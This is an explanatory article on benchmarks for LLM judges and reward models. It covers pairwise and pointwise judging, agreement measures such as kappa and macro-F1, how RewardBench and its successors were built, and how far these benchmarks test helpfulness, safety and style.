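# Benchmarks for LLM judges and how they cover helpfulness, safety and style

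## What a judge model is and what testing one involves

A judge model, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades, compares or ranks text, usually text written by other language models. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, to pick the best of several candidate answers and to supply the training signal for new models. Judges make mistakes, so researchers test them with judge benchmarks, which score the judge rather than the models whose text it grades. Each item in a benchmark has a reference verdict, which counts as the right answer. This verdict may come from human raters or follow from how the researchers built the item.

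The name comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, and their reasons for the method still hold. They took human evaluation as the standard to match but found it slow and costly. Collecting about 3,000 votes took 58 people, mostly graduate students. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference answer. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) point out in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that these counts often correlate weakly with human judgment on complex or creative tasks.

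The case for using a model as the judge is stronger when a test is large. *HealthBench*, a test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 grading criteria, so grading a single model takes more than 48,000 small decisions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tried 21 models as judges and lists their April 2026 prices, which range from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If each decision takes 2,000 tokens of input, a full round costs roughly $15 to $500, far less than a panel of physicians would.

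### What the judge receives and returns

Suppose that Sam has to turn down Priya's dinner invitation for Thursday because Sam is away next week, and asks two chatbots for a reply. One draft is warm:

> Hi Priya, thank you so much for thinking of me! I'm away next week, so sadly I'll have to miss dinner on Thursday. I hope you all have a lovely evening. Warmly, Sam

The other is curt:

> Priya, thank you for the invitation. I am away next week and cannot attend on Thursday. Regards, Sam

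Both texts are correct and polite, and they contain the same facts. Under the scheme in *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a judge evaluating them receives up to four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the text and, optionally, a reference answer. It returns a result, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

In pairwise judging, the judge reads Sam's request and both emails, then picks one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it reads one email and gives it a score, say 8 out of 10. In listwise judging, it reads several emails together and ranks them.

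Pairwise judging suits drafts that differ only slightly, but the number of calls to the judge grows quickly as drafts are added. Ten drafts make 45 pairs, and the tournament in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) runs every pair in both orders because judges tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt (position bias). That makes 90 calls, whereas pointwise judging needs ten. A draft earns one point if it wins in both orders, and each draft gets half a point if the verdict changes with the order.

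Zheng and colleagues warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Some tasks still need pointwise scores. Marking one student's solution against a rubric, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), requires a grade that is meaningful on its own. An evaluator also cannot safely convert one kind of verdict into the other. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4, yet not reliably choose the first when it sees the two together. It may also choose A over B and B over C without choosing A over C.

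A rubric, meaning a set of written criteria, narrows the judge's task. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) sorts rubric protocols by how fine-grained the verdict is, whether the judge writes a critique before or after it, and whether one call covers a single criterion or all of them. Commonly, each call covers one criterion, and the judge writes a critique and then answers yes or no. For Sam's request, the criteria might be that the email declines, gives the reason and stays polite. Both drafts would pass all three, so this rubric cannot separate them, while a five-point scale for warmth would. Scales can bring back position bias, though, even when the judge sees only one response. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a list of score options works rather like a multiple-choice question, with judges favouring options at particular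 places in the list.

A reference answer helps most where there is a right answer. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers to each in both orders, for 20 trials. With the ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately first and the researchers included that solution in the grading prompt as a reference. Sam's email has no such right answer. A reference would be just one more acceptable email, and if it were warm, the judge might mark the curt draft down for not resembling it.

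### Prompted judges and reward models

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with grading instructions in its prompt. The evaluator can change the question from "which is more helpful?" to "which is warmer?" by editing one line. But *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that this kind of judge's verdicts may vary with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness in how the model generates text.

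Developers train a reward model to score responses, usually so that the scores can steer the training of another model. The classic form takes a request and one response and outputs a single number (a scalar). It might give the warm email 2.1 and the curt one 1.7. *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge benchmark, counts the response with the higher number as the model's preference. The number comes without an explanation, and the criteria behind it come from the training data. If the people whose choices went into that data liked warm emails, warmth raises the score, and the evaluator can't change that by editing an instruction.

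Generative reward models state their score or ranking in the text they write. The version in *Libra* (2025) takes the request, a set of responses and the evaluation criteria, so it closely resembles a prompted judge. One survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), classes LLM-as-a-judge as the most common generative reward model. *RM-R1* (2025) treats models that reason before giving a verdict as a separate group. The model in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) writes out its reasoning first and accepts exactly two responses, which leaves room in its output for the reasoning. Long reasoning takes computing time, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that it may lead a model to overthink.

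The term "judge" covers quite different kinds of model. A prompted judge and a generative reward model can both take the question "Which of these two drafts sounds more like Sam?" along with some of Sam's old emails, but a scalar reward model can rank the drafts only by what it learned to score in training.

### Four questions about the same two emails

Neither email is clearly more helpful. Sam wanted a refusal with a reason, and both emails give one. A judge could reasonably call it a tie, or pick either email if Sam had mentioned a purpose, such as staying on good terms with Priya or clearing thirty messages before lunch.

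Safety is easier to judge because neither email could harm anyone. Both emails pass, so a judge that called the warm one safer would be wrong.

People disagree about which of two drafts is better written. One reader may find a warm draft gracious and a curt one cold, while another finds the warm draft gushing and the curt one clean.

The answer to "Which sounds more like this sender's earlier emails?" depends on facts outside the two drafts. If Sam's earlier emails are two plain sentences and end with "Regards", the answer is the curt draft, even for a reader who prefers the warm one. The same two drafts can therefore correctly receive two ties, a split vote and a clear win for the curt one, depending on the question.

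Much confusion about judges and style comes from running three different abilities together.

*Style invariance* means giving the same verdict when only the style of a response changes. Evaluators want it when style is irrelevant to the test. Suppose a third draft doesn't mention that Sam is away. A judge that checks whether the email gives the reason should rank both the warm and the curt draft above it. Evaluators sometimes ask for invariance explicitly. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests instructions for judges to ignore formatting, polish and length while still choosing the better answer when the substance differs.

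*Style discrimination* means telling two styles apart, or saying which of two texts is closer to a given sample. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally. The judge receives a reference text T_ref and two candidates, T₊ and T₋, of which T₊ is closer in style to the reference. It has to compute a function f: (T_ref, T₊, T₋) → {+, −}, and the correct output is +. In Sam's case T_ref is an old email, and the paper's material includes business emails from the energy company Enron. In such tests, a judge can sometimes pick the right text by its topic instead of its style. One of the datasets in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids this by pairing texts that two people wrote in answer to the same prompt. The task also has a pointwise form, used in *PersonalBench* (2026),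 in which the judge receives one known text and one new one and answers yes or no to whether the same person could plausibly have written both, going by style alone.

*Style preference* is a judgment of which of two competent texts is better written. Raters may reasonably disagree, so the reference verdict can only record what some group of people preferred.

A high score for one of these abilities is poor evidence for the others. For example, a judge that ignored style would have perfect style invariance, but it could only guess which draft sounds like Sam.

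### Measures of agreement

Accuracy, which some researchers call exact match or raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference verdict. It depends heavily on how researchers treat ties. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes excluding ties and 66% including them. Random guessing would score about 50% and 33%, respectively.

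In pairwise judging, accuracy on a single order can hide position bias. A test can expose it by showing each pair in both orders and counting an item as right only if the judge gets it right both times. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this measure consistent accuracy, and *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) calls it pair accuracy. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of emails, with no ties allowed, and is right in both orders on 70, in only one order on 20 and in neither on 10. Its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 80%, its consistent accuracy is 70% and its flip rate, the share of verdicts that change with the order, is 20%. A coin toss would score 50% on ordinary accuracy and 25% on consistent accuracy. Current judges still change their verdicts when the order changes. In *CodeHOI* (2026), where judges including Claude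 Opus 5.5 compared rendered hand movements, reversing the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of preferences.

Test-retest reliability measures whether a judge gives the same verdicts when it judges the same items again. As Norman and colleagues observe, a judge that always picks the first email would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

Accuracy also misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a human rater reads 100 drafts and answers the question "does this sound like Sam?" with yes for 80 and no for 20. Judge A tries to tell which drafts sound like Sam, while Judge B answers yes every time and is still 80% accurate.

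| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge yes, human yes | 75 | 80 |
| Judge yes, human no | 15 | 20 |
| Judge no, human yes | 5 | 0 |
| Judge no, human no | 5 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |

Macro-F1 gives the two answers equal weight. For each answer, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the items on which judge and human both gave that answer, FP those on which only the judge gave it, and FN those on which only the human did. For Judge A, F1 is 150/170 = 0.88 on "yes" and 10/30 = 0.33 on "no", and macro-F1 is their average, 0.61. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 as its main measure because of this equal weighting, since the responses its judge graded failed more criteria than they met.

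Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept its own proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. Judge A marks 90 drafts yes and the human marks 80, so p_e = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same observed agreement can give quite different kappas. Three language models that classified grading criteria in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) also had an observed agreement of 0.80, but chance agreement was 0.65, so kappa (in Fleiss's version for more than two raters) was about 0.43.

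Kappa, however, can be very low even when raters hardly ever disagree, if nearly every item has the same right answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* leaves it out for that reason. Researchers disagree about how to interpret kappa figures for judges. For scores on a scale, they often report a correlation instead, which shows whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Correlation does not reveal whether a judge gives every email two points too many.

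### Agreement among the humans

A judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same items. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. A judge can exceed the human figure because it may side with the majority more often than a single person does.

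Medical evaluations now use this comparison to choose or approve a judge. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items (kappa 0.512), and their F1 against each other, 0.756, was the reference line for choosing a judge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* scores each of three physicians against a reference from the other two. The judge passes if its macro-F1 is at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their mean.

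People tend to agree less about style. In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, the agreement ratio among annotators was 0.779 for preferences about content, 0.641 for style and 0.400 for how useful a text was as a basis for copy-editing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites kappas of 0.3 to 0.6 among people rating generated text on subjective tasks. A judge that matches individual raters 65% of the time on "which is better written?" may therefore do about as well as another person, but the same score on "does the email decline the invitation?" would be a failure.

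However, human agreement does not always limit how accurate a judge can be, because some questions, such as who wrote an email, have a recorded answer. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* leaves human raters out of its style comparisons because earlier work had found trained classifiers more reliable than untrained people at this task. If five strangers cannot agree on which draft sounds like Sam, a judge with Sam's old emails in its prompt might still choose correctly, and its choice can be checked against the sender's name.

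## What the main judge benchmarks contain

A judge's score on a benchmark only reflects the kinds of question in it, and the best-known benchmarks contain quite different kinds. The first, MT-Bench, started as a way to compare chatbots. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. For instance, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions, and human raters voted for the answers they preferred. These votes also made MT-Bench a judge benchmark, because researchers could count how often a judge agreed with the human raters.

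Most of the English benchmarks that followed replaced the open vote with items in which one response is clearly better. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, in which only one response in each pair follows the instruction. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) is a broad test for reward models, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is its harder successor. *JudgeBench* pairs right and wrong answers to difficult problems. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers. The other five benchmarks in the table below include languages other than English, and their details come from the comparison in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026).

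| Benchmark | Year | Items | Source of reference verdicts | What judges are scored on | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2023 | 80 questions, about 3,000 votes | Human raters | Overall preference | Pairwise, with ties |
| LLMBar | 2023 | 419 pairs | The benchmark's authors | Instruction following | Pairwise |
| RewardBench | 2024 | 2,985 pairs | How each pair was built, with manual checks | Chat, harder chat, safety, reasoning | Pairwise |
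| JudgeBench | 2024 | 620 pairs | Answer keys and code tests | Correctness | Pairwise, in both orders |
| RM-Bench | 2024 | 1,327 prompts | Answer keys, code tests and human checks | Correctness and safety | Pairwise, nine comparisons per prompt |
| M-RewardBench | 2024 | 2,869 pairs in each of 23 languages | RewardBench, through translation | As in RewardBench | Pairwise |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | 1,865 prompts | Programs, models or people, depending on the domain | Six domains | Best of four, plus a set with many right answers |
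| REPA | 2025 | 1,003 pairs in Russian | Human raters | Eleven criteria | Pairwise, with "both good" and "both bad" |
| MM-Eval | 2026 | 4,981 pairs in 18 languages | Human preferences and automated comparisons | Response quality across languages | Pairwise |
| MENLO | 2026 | 6,423 pairs in 47 language varieties | Human raters | Native-like quality | Ratings from 1 to 5, and preferences |
| PRIMEAPE | 2026 | 2,205 pairs in 7 languages | Human raters | Relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety, overall quality | Pairwise for each criterion, with ties |

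The table gives each benchmark's year of first release, except for MM-Eval and MENLO, where it gives the publication year that Mikhailov and colleagues cite. The item counts depend on how an item is defined. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same counts as the table for LLMBar, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, but gives 4,796 instances for MT-Bench and 8,108 for RewardBench.

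### How RewardBench was assembled

Each item in RewardBench is a prompt with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and a model passes if it scores the chosen one higher. Lambert and colleagues took most of the material from existing datasets and sorted it into four sections.

The chat section has 358 pairs, each with a good answer and a much worse one. In its easiest subset, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early model. Other pairs match an MT-Bench answer rated 10 with one rated 1. These pairs do little to distinguish between models. In the 2024 results, the ten highest-ranked open models all scored above 96% on this section.

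Harder chat (456 pairs) combines all 419 pairs from LLMBar with 37 pairs of MT-Bench answers that have similar ratings. The same ten models scored between 51% and 77% on these pairs.

The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, a model should refuse the prompt, and the chosen response is a refusal. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains an alarming word, and the chosen response answers it. A model that always preferred refusals would therefore score 66% on safety.

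Reasoning is the largest section, with 1,431 pairs. It has 164 pairs of correct and buggy code in each of six programming languages, and the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens. The other 447 pairs are mathematics problems, in which the chosen solution is a human-written reference and the rejected one is a model's failed attempt. A judge might pass some of these by recognising machine-written text instead of finding the error. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the format of the reasoning items may contain spurious cues of this sort.

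The benchmark also has a fifth section of about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets, covering helpful dialogue, forum answers and summaries. This section gets half the weight of each of the others in the final score because its labels are noisy and its tasks loosely defined. The four main sections count equally, whatever their size, so reasoning makes up only 22% of the final score even though it has 48% of the items in those four sections.

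### How RewardBench 2 differs

Malik and colleagues wanted prompts that models had not seen before, so about 70% of theirs are unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots, collected with the users' consent. Each ordinary item has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time, instead of 50% with two responses. A reward model scores all four responses. A prompted judge either sees all four together and picks the best, or rates each one separately from 1 to 10. The researchers tried both methods and kept the better result. Judges often gave several responses the same rating when they rated them separately.

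The six domains get their reference verdicts in different ways:

| Domain | Items | How right and wrong responses were made and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | A model rewrites the prompt slightly, and answers to the altered prompt serve as off-topic responses |
| Factuality | 475 | Models answer normally or with instructions to add subtle errors, and two models label the answers |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics say when to refuse, and people check every item |
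| Mathematics | 183 | The most common answer among many attempts becomes the key, and people check every item |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks a constraint such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Ties | 102 | The authors write questions with many equally good answers |

Focus is similar in design to LLMBar. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong responses are sensible but answer a different question, discussing the bomb's effect on international relations or the environment, or public opinion about it.

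The factuality domain has a weakness as a test of judges because LLM judges produced its reference verdicts. GPT-4o labelled the answers as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed and spot-checked the rest. This filtering probably removed many of the items that judges find hardest, and any error the two models share would remain in the reference verdicts.

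In the instruction-following domain, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise a judge would have to decide whether a poor response that obeys the constraint is better than a good one that breaks it, and there is no agreed answer to that.

Ties is the most unusual domain. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good judge should prefer every one of them to "brown" without much preferring red to green. The score combines two conditions. First, the lowest-scored right answer must beat the highest-scored wrong one. Second, the gap between right and wrong must exceed the spread among the right answers:

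min(right) − max(wrong) > max(right) − min(right)

If a reward model scores red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 2.0, it meets both conditions, because the gap between green and brown (2.6) is larger than the spread between red and green (0.4). With scores of 9, 5 and 4, it would still rank the answers correctly, but it would fail the second condition because the gap of 1 is smaller than the spread of 4.

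*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and uses the other 1,763 items, because Ties does not fit a setup in which the judge picks one best response.

### Testing the claim about helpfulness and safety

People often say that judge benchmarks concentrate on helpfulness and safety. Checking this against item counts requires deciding what each subset measures. The next table groups Focus, precise instruction following and both RewardBench chat sections under helpfulness or instruction following. It groups mathematics, code, reasoning, knowledge, factuality and Ties under correctness. The chat items in RM-Bench are also under correctness because their rejected responses contain planted factual errors.

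| Benchmark | Items | Helpfulness or instruction following | Correctness | Safety | Style as a separate criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 questions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMBar | 419 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 27% | 48% | 25% | 0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 35% | 41% | 24% | 0% |
| JudgeBench | 620 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
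| PRIMEAPE | 11,025 verdicts | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

RewardBench, RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench together contain 6,797 items, with no pair counted twice. LLMBar is not added separately because RewardBench already includes it. Of these items, 54% test correctness, 24% safety and 22% helpfulness or instruction following. Helpfulness and safety together make up less than half, so by this count the claim is wrong.

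Coverage of helpfulness and safety looks better when measured by score weights instead of item counts. Without the older datasets, RewardBench's final score is half chat, a quarter safety and a quarter reasoning, so helpfulness and safety make up 75% of it. In RewardBench 2, where the six domains count equally, they make up 50%. If each of the 3,355 human judgments that Mikhailov and colleagues list for MT-Bench counts as an item, helpfulness rises to 48% of the pool, and helpfulness and safety together to 64%, though all those judgments concern answers to the same 80 questions.

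"Helpfulness" can also be defined broadly. Zheng and colleagues describe accuracy, relevance and creativity as dimensions of it. Under that definition, a correct proof is helpful, and the claim is barely informative because it is true of nearly everything in the six English benchmarks.

The last column is the same under any of these choices, because none of the 6,797 items has a reference verdict about style. Style may well have influenced MT-Bench voters, but we can't tell how much from a single overall vote.

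### Style as a distraction

Style appears in the English benchmarks mostly as something the judge should ignore, not as something it has to distinguish. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the response that strays from the instruction often has a more polished tone. RM-Bench has short, detailed and Markdown-formatted versions of every response, and the judge should prefer the correct response in all nine combinations of versions. Both responses in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so that style gives fewer clues about which one is correct. Lambert and colleagues tried to make the chosen responses in RewardBench no longer than the rejected ones.

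Zeng and colleagues give several reasons for treating style this way, starting with disagreement among raters. The expert annotators of LLMBar agreed with each other on 94% of comparisons, but agreement was only 63% in MT-Bench and 66% in AlpacaFarm, an earlier preference dataset. Zeng and colleagues argue that labels with such low agreement are a poor basis for choosing a judge, and that instruction following and factual correctness are arguably more important. They add that models can easily pick up an engaging tone by imitation, whereas even the strongest models of 2023 struggled to follow instructions. This is a fair point about a generally pleasant tone, but it does not show that models can easily match, or recognise, the way one particular person writes.

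Lambert and colleagues had a similar concern. Accuracy on older preference test sets is limited to about 60% to 70% because the annotators disagreed, so Lambert's team looked for pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. Malik and colleagues also object to preference labels because developers train models to do well on benchmarks, so building one group's tastes into a benchmark could spread those tastes to the models. They left "subjective matters" out of the safety domain, along with three other categories in which opinions about good behaviour are still changing.

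*JudgeBench* has the most explicit ranking of priorities. A response should first follow the instruction, then be factually and logically correct, and only then match people's stylistic preferences. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but does not address the question. *JudgeBench* also argues that on hard problems, hurried human raters tend to reward answers that are longer or sound plausible.

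This ranking is a good reason to test correctness before style, but it doesn't justify testing only correctness. Sam's two drafts both follow the instruction and contain no errors, so under the ranking, style should decide between them. As models improve, more comparisons will probably be like this.

Other likely reasons for leaving style out are inferred from how researchers built the benchmarks, not stated in the papers. One is the cost of human raters. PRIMEAPE's annotators took 12 minutes per pair on average, at $25 an hour, or about $11,000 for 2,205 pairs before any checking, though each pair yielded five verdicts with written reasons.

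Some benchmarks also reuse material from earlier ones. RewardBench includes LLMBar and part of MT-Bench. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench and M-RewardBench then drew on RewardBench's prompts, so choices made in 2023 and early 2024 shaped much of what later benchmarks contain.

A third possible cause is the way researchers validate a benchmark for reward models. Malik and colleagues checked theirs by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, covering mathematics, code, factual questions, general reasoning, instruction following and chat. Average scores on the benchmark correlated strongly (0.87) with average scores on the seven tests. Focus and Ties correlated less well, which Malik and colleagues attributed to the tests not covering those skills. Items on matching someone's style would have the same problem, because they could measure a real ability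 and still look useless by this check.

### Wider coverage in 2025 and 2026

The move towards correctness began before 2025. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists AceMath-RewardBench, a mathematics benchmark from 2024, and RMB, a benchmark from the same year that spans 49 real-world scenarios. The benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. Its first part records human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, and the second pairs correct answers with incorrect ones on five existing tests. RewardBench 2 added factuality as a separate domain in 2025.

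Coverage of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, has grown in separate benchmarks. Malik and colleagues mention AgentRewardBench (2025), which tests how well judges assess web-browsing agents, and a 2024 benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents. None of the eleven benchmarks in the first table has a category for agents, so a high score on any of them is weak evidence that a judge can follow a long record of actions and tell whether the task was done.

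A more general limitation was that the responses were short. Chen and colleagues found that average response length in seven earlier judge benchmarks ranged from 94 to 446 tokens. The median in LLMBar is 49 tokens, about the length of Sam's warm email. Responses in their own LongJudgeBench (2026), which include research reports and creative writing, average about 9,250 tokens.

Language coverage has widened the most, but a benchmark can add languages without adding new kinds of question. M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench, so it presumably keeps the original's emphasis on chat, safety and reasoning. MENLO has 6,423 pairs across 47 language varieties, an average of about 137 per variety. If a judge were right on 70% of 137 pairs, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish two similar judges in a single language.

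The multilingual work also added style to the grading criteria. REPA, MENLO and PRIMEAPE all go beyond correctness and safety, and all three use human raters. This is again an inference, but they plausibly grade style because a response in Hindi or Yoruba can be accurate and still read like a translation from English.

REPA has human preferences on eleven separate criteria for each pair of Russian responses, so evaluators can see whether a judge does well on one criterion and badly on another, which an overall vote would not show. Raters can also mark both responses as good or both as bad. An ordinary tie does not separate these cases, but the difference matters when someone is deciding whether a text is fit to send. MENLO collects both ratings from 1 to 5 and preferences, so it can test pointwise and pairwise judges on the same material. It covers native-like quality, which depends on how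 a text reads to speakers of the language.

PRIMEAPE covers naturalness most explicitly. For this criterion, annotators chose the response that was more "human-like". Mikhailov and colleagues started with 125 English instructions, 100 from an existing chatbot test and 25 asking for summaries of news articles, and translated 20 of them into six other languages. Five models answered each instruction, giving ten pairs of responses for each. Annotators rejected 245 of the 2,450 pairs, and 56% of the remaining 2,205 are in English.

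Naturalness is still a narrow part of style. Sam's warm and curt drafts could both pass as human, so a judge could rightly call them a tie on naturalness even if one sounded nothing like Sam. The naturalness question also includes no sample of anyone's writing, so it does not test style discrimination.

PRIMEAPE is a much larger test of naturalness than of safety, even though both criteria have the same number of verdicts, because far more of the safety verdicts are ties. Annotators rated 94.6% of pairs equal on safety, leaving only about 120 pairs in which one response was safer. On naturalness, they rated 38.4% equal, leaving roughly 1,360 pairs with a winner.

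The share of ties varies widely between languages, however. On naturalness, ties make up 2.5% of the Hindi verdicts and 95.1% of the French ones. Models may write more natural French than Hindi, so that the French responses differ less in naturalness, but the annotators may also have had different thresholds for calling a tie. On overall quality, ties make up 2.0% of verdicts in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu, a closely related language with the same 20 instructions. Only about five of the 103 French pairs have a winner on naturalness, so a judge that always answered "tie" would be 95% accurate on that measure.

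## Agreement with human raters

The most direct test of an LLM judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people who read the same texts. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the result still shows how much an agreement figure depends on which texts people compare and how researchers count ties.

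The answers came from six models of very different quality: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three small open models. GPT-4, grading on a ten-point scale, gave its own answers an average of 8.99 and LLaMA-13B's an average of 2.61. Many pairs therefore had an obvious winner. When Zheng and colleagues split the votes by pair of models, agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Someone choosing between two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

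The 85% agreement figure also excludes ties, and including them lowers it to 66%. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. For first-turn answers, GPT-4 and the human rater both picked a winner in 859 of 1,343 comparisons, and they agreed on about 730 of those. In the other 484, at least one verdict was a tie, and the two agreed on only about 156, or 32%. The same calculation for two human experts gives about 27% agreement on such comparisons.

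Leaving out ties raises the agreement rates of weak judges in particular. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with voters 87%, 83% and 84% of the time without ties, which makes them look nearly equal. With ties, the figures were 64%, 54% and 53%. A judge with a strong position bias often changes its verdict when the answers swap places, and the tie-free figure excludes those comparisons, leaving mostly easier ones.

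### Twenty-one judges on the same benchmark

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison in March and April 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers, ranging from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their whole study covers 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, with separate procedures for agreement, consistency and bias. To measure agreement on MT-Bench, they used the same prompt template for every judge and asked for one verdict on each of 2,391 comparisons, at temperature 0 (the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable). They switched off or restricted the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so the results may understate how well those models judge when they can reason first.

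Raw agreement with the human votes ranged from 0.788 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.851 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, with the highest value for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose raw agreement was 0.849. That is almost the same as GPT-4's 85% in 2023, so agreement has barely changed in three years despite better models, although the two studies treat a judge's own ties differently.

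Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench is 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, a difference they call "kappa deflation". The two numbers cover different sets of items, but they conclude from the difference that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability to tell good answers from bad by that much. Such an overstatement would be a serious problem for the many evaluations that report only raw agreement.

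### Where the 33 to 41 points come from

The raw figure covers only the comparisons in which the human picked a winner. Norman and colleagues don't state whether kappa has the same restriction, but they list the MT-Bench answers as "A/B/Tie" and put chance agreement at about one third, which makes sense only if ties are among the possible answers. The arithmetic points the same way. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had agreed with people on 84.9% of all three-way verdicts, its kappa would have been

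κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The reported kappa is 0.511. Getting 0.511 from a raw agreement of 0.849 would require a chance agreement of 0.69, and chance agreement is that high only when one answer is far more common than the others. Working backwards from the reported kappa gives the three-way agreement:

p_o = 0.333 + 0.511 × 0.667 = 0.67

So Gemini 3.1 Pro probably agreed with people on about 67% of all comparisons, close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023. Its gap of 34 points then has two parts of roughly equal size. Putting the ties back lowers agreement from 0.849 to 0.674, and the correction for chance lowers it from there to 0.511. The same calculation for other judges gives similar results:

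| Judge | Raw agreement, no human ties | Kappa | Implied three-way agreement | Points lost to ties | Points lost to chance correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.67 | 17.5 | 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.66 | 18.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 | 0.457 | 0.64 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 | 0.63 | 21.6 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.788 | 0.376 | 0.58 | 20.4 | 20.8 |

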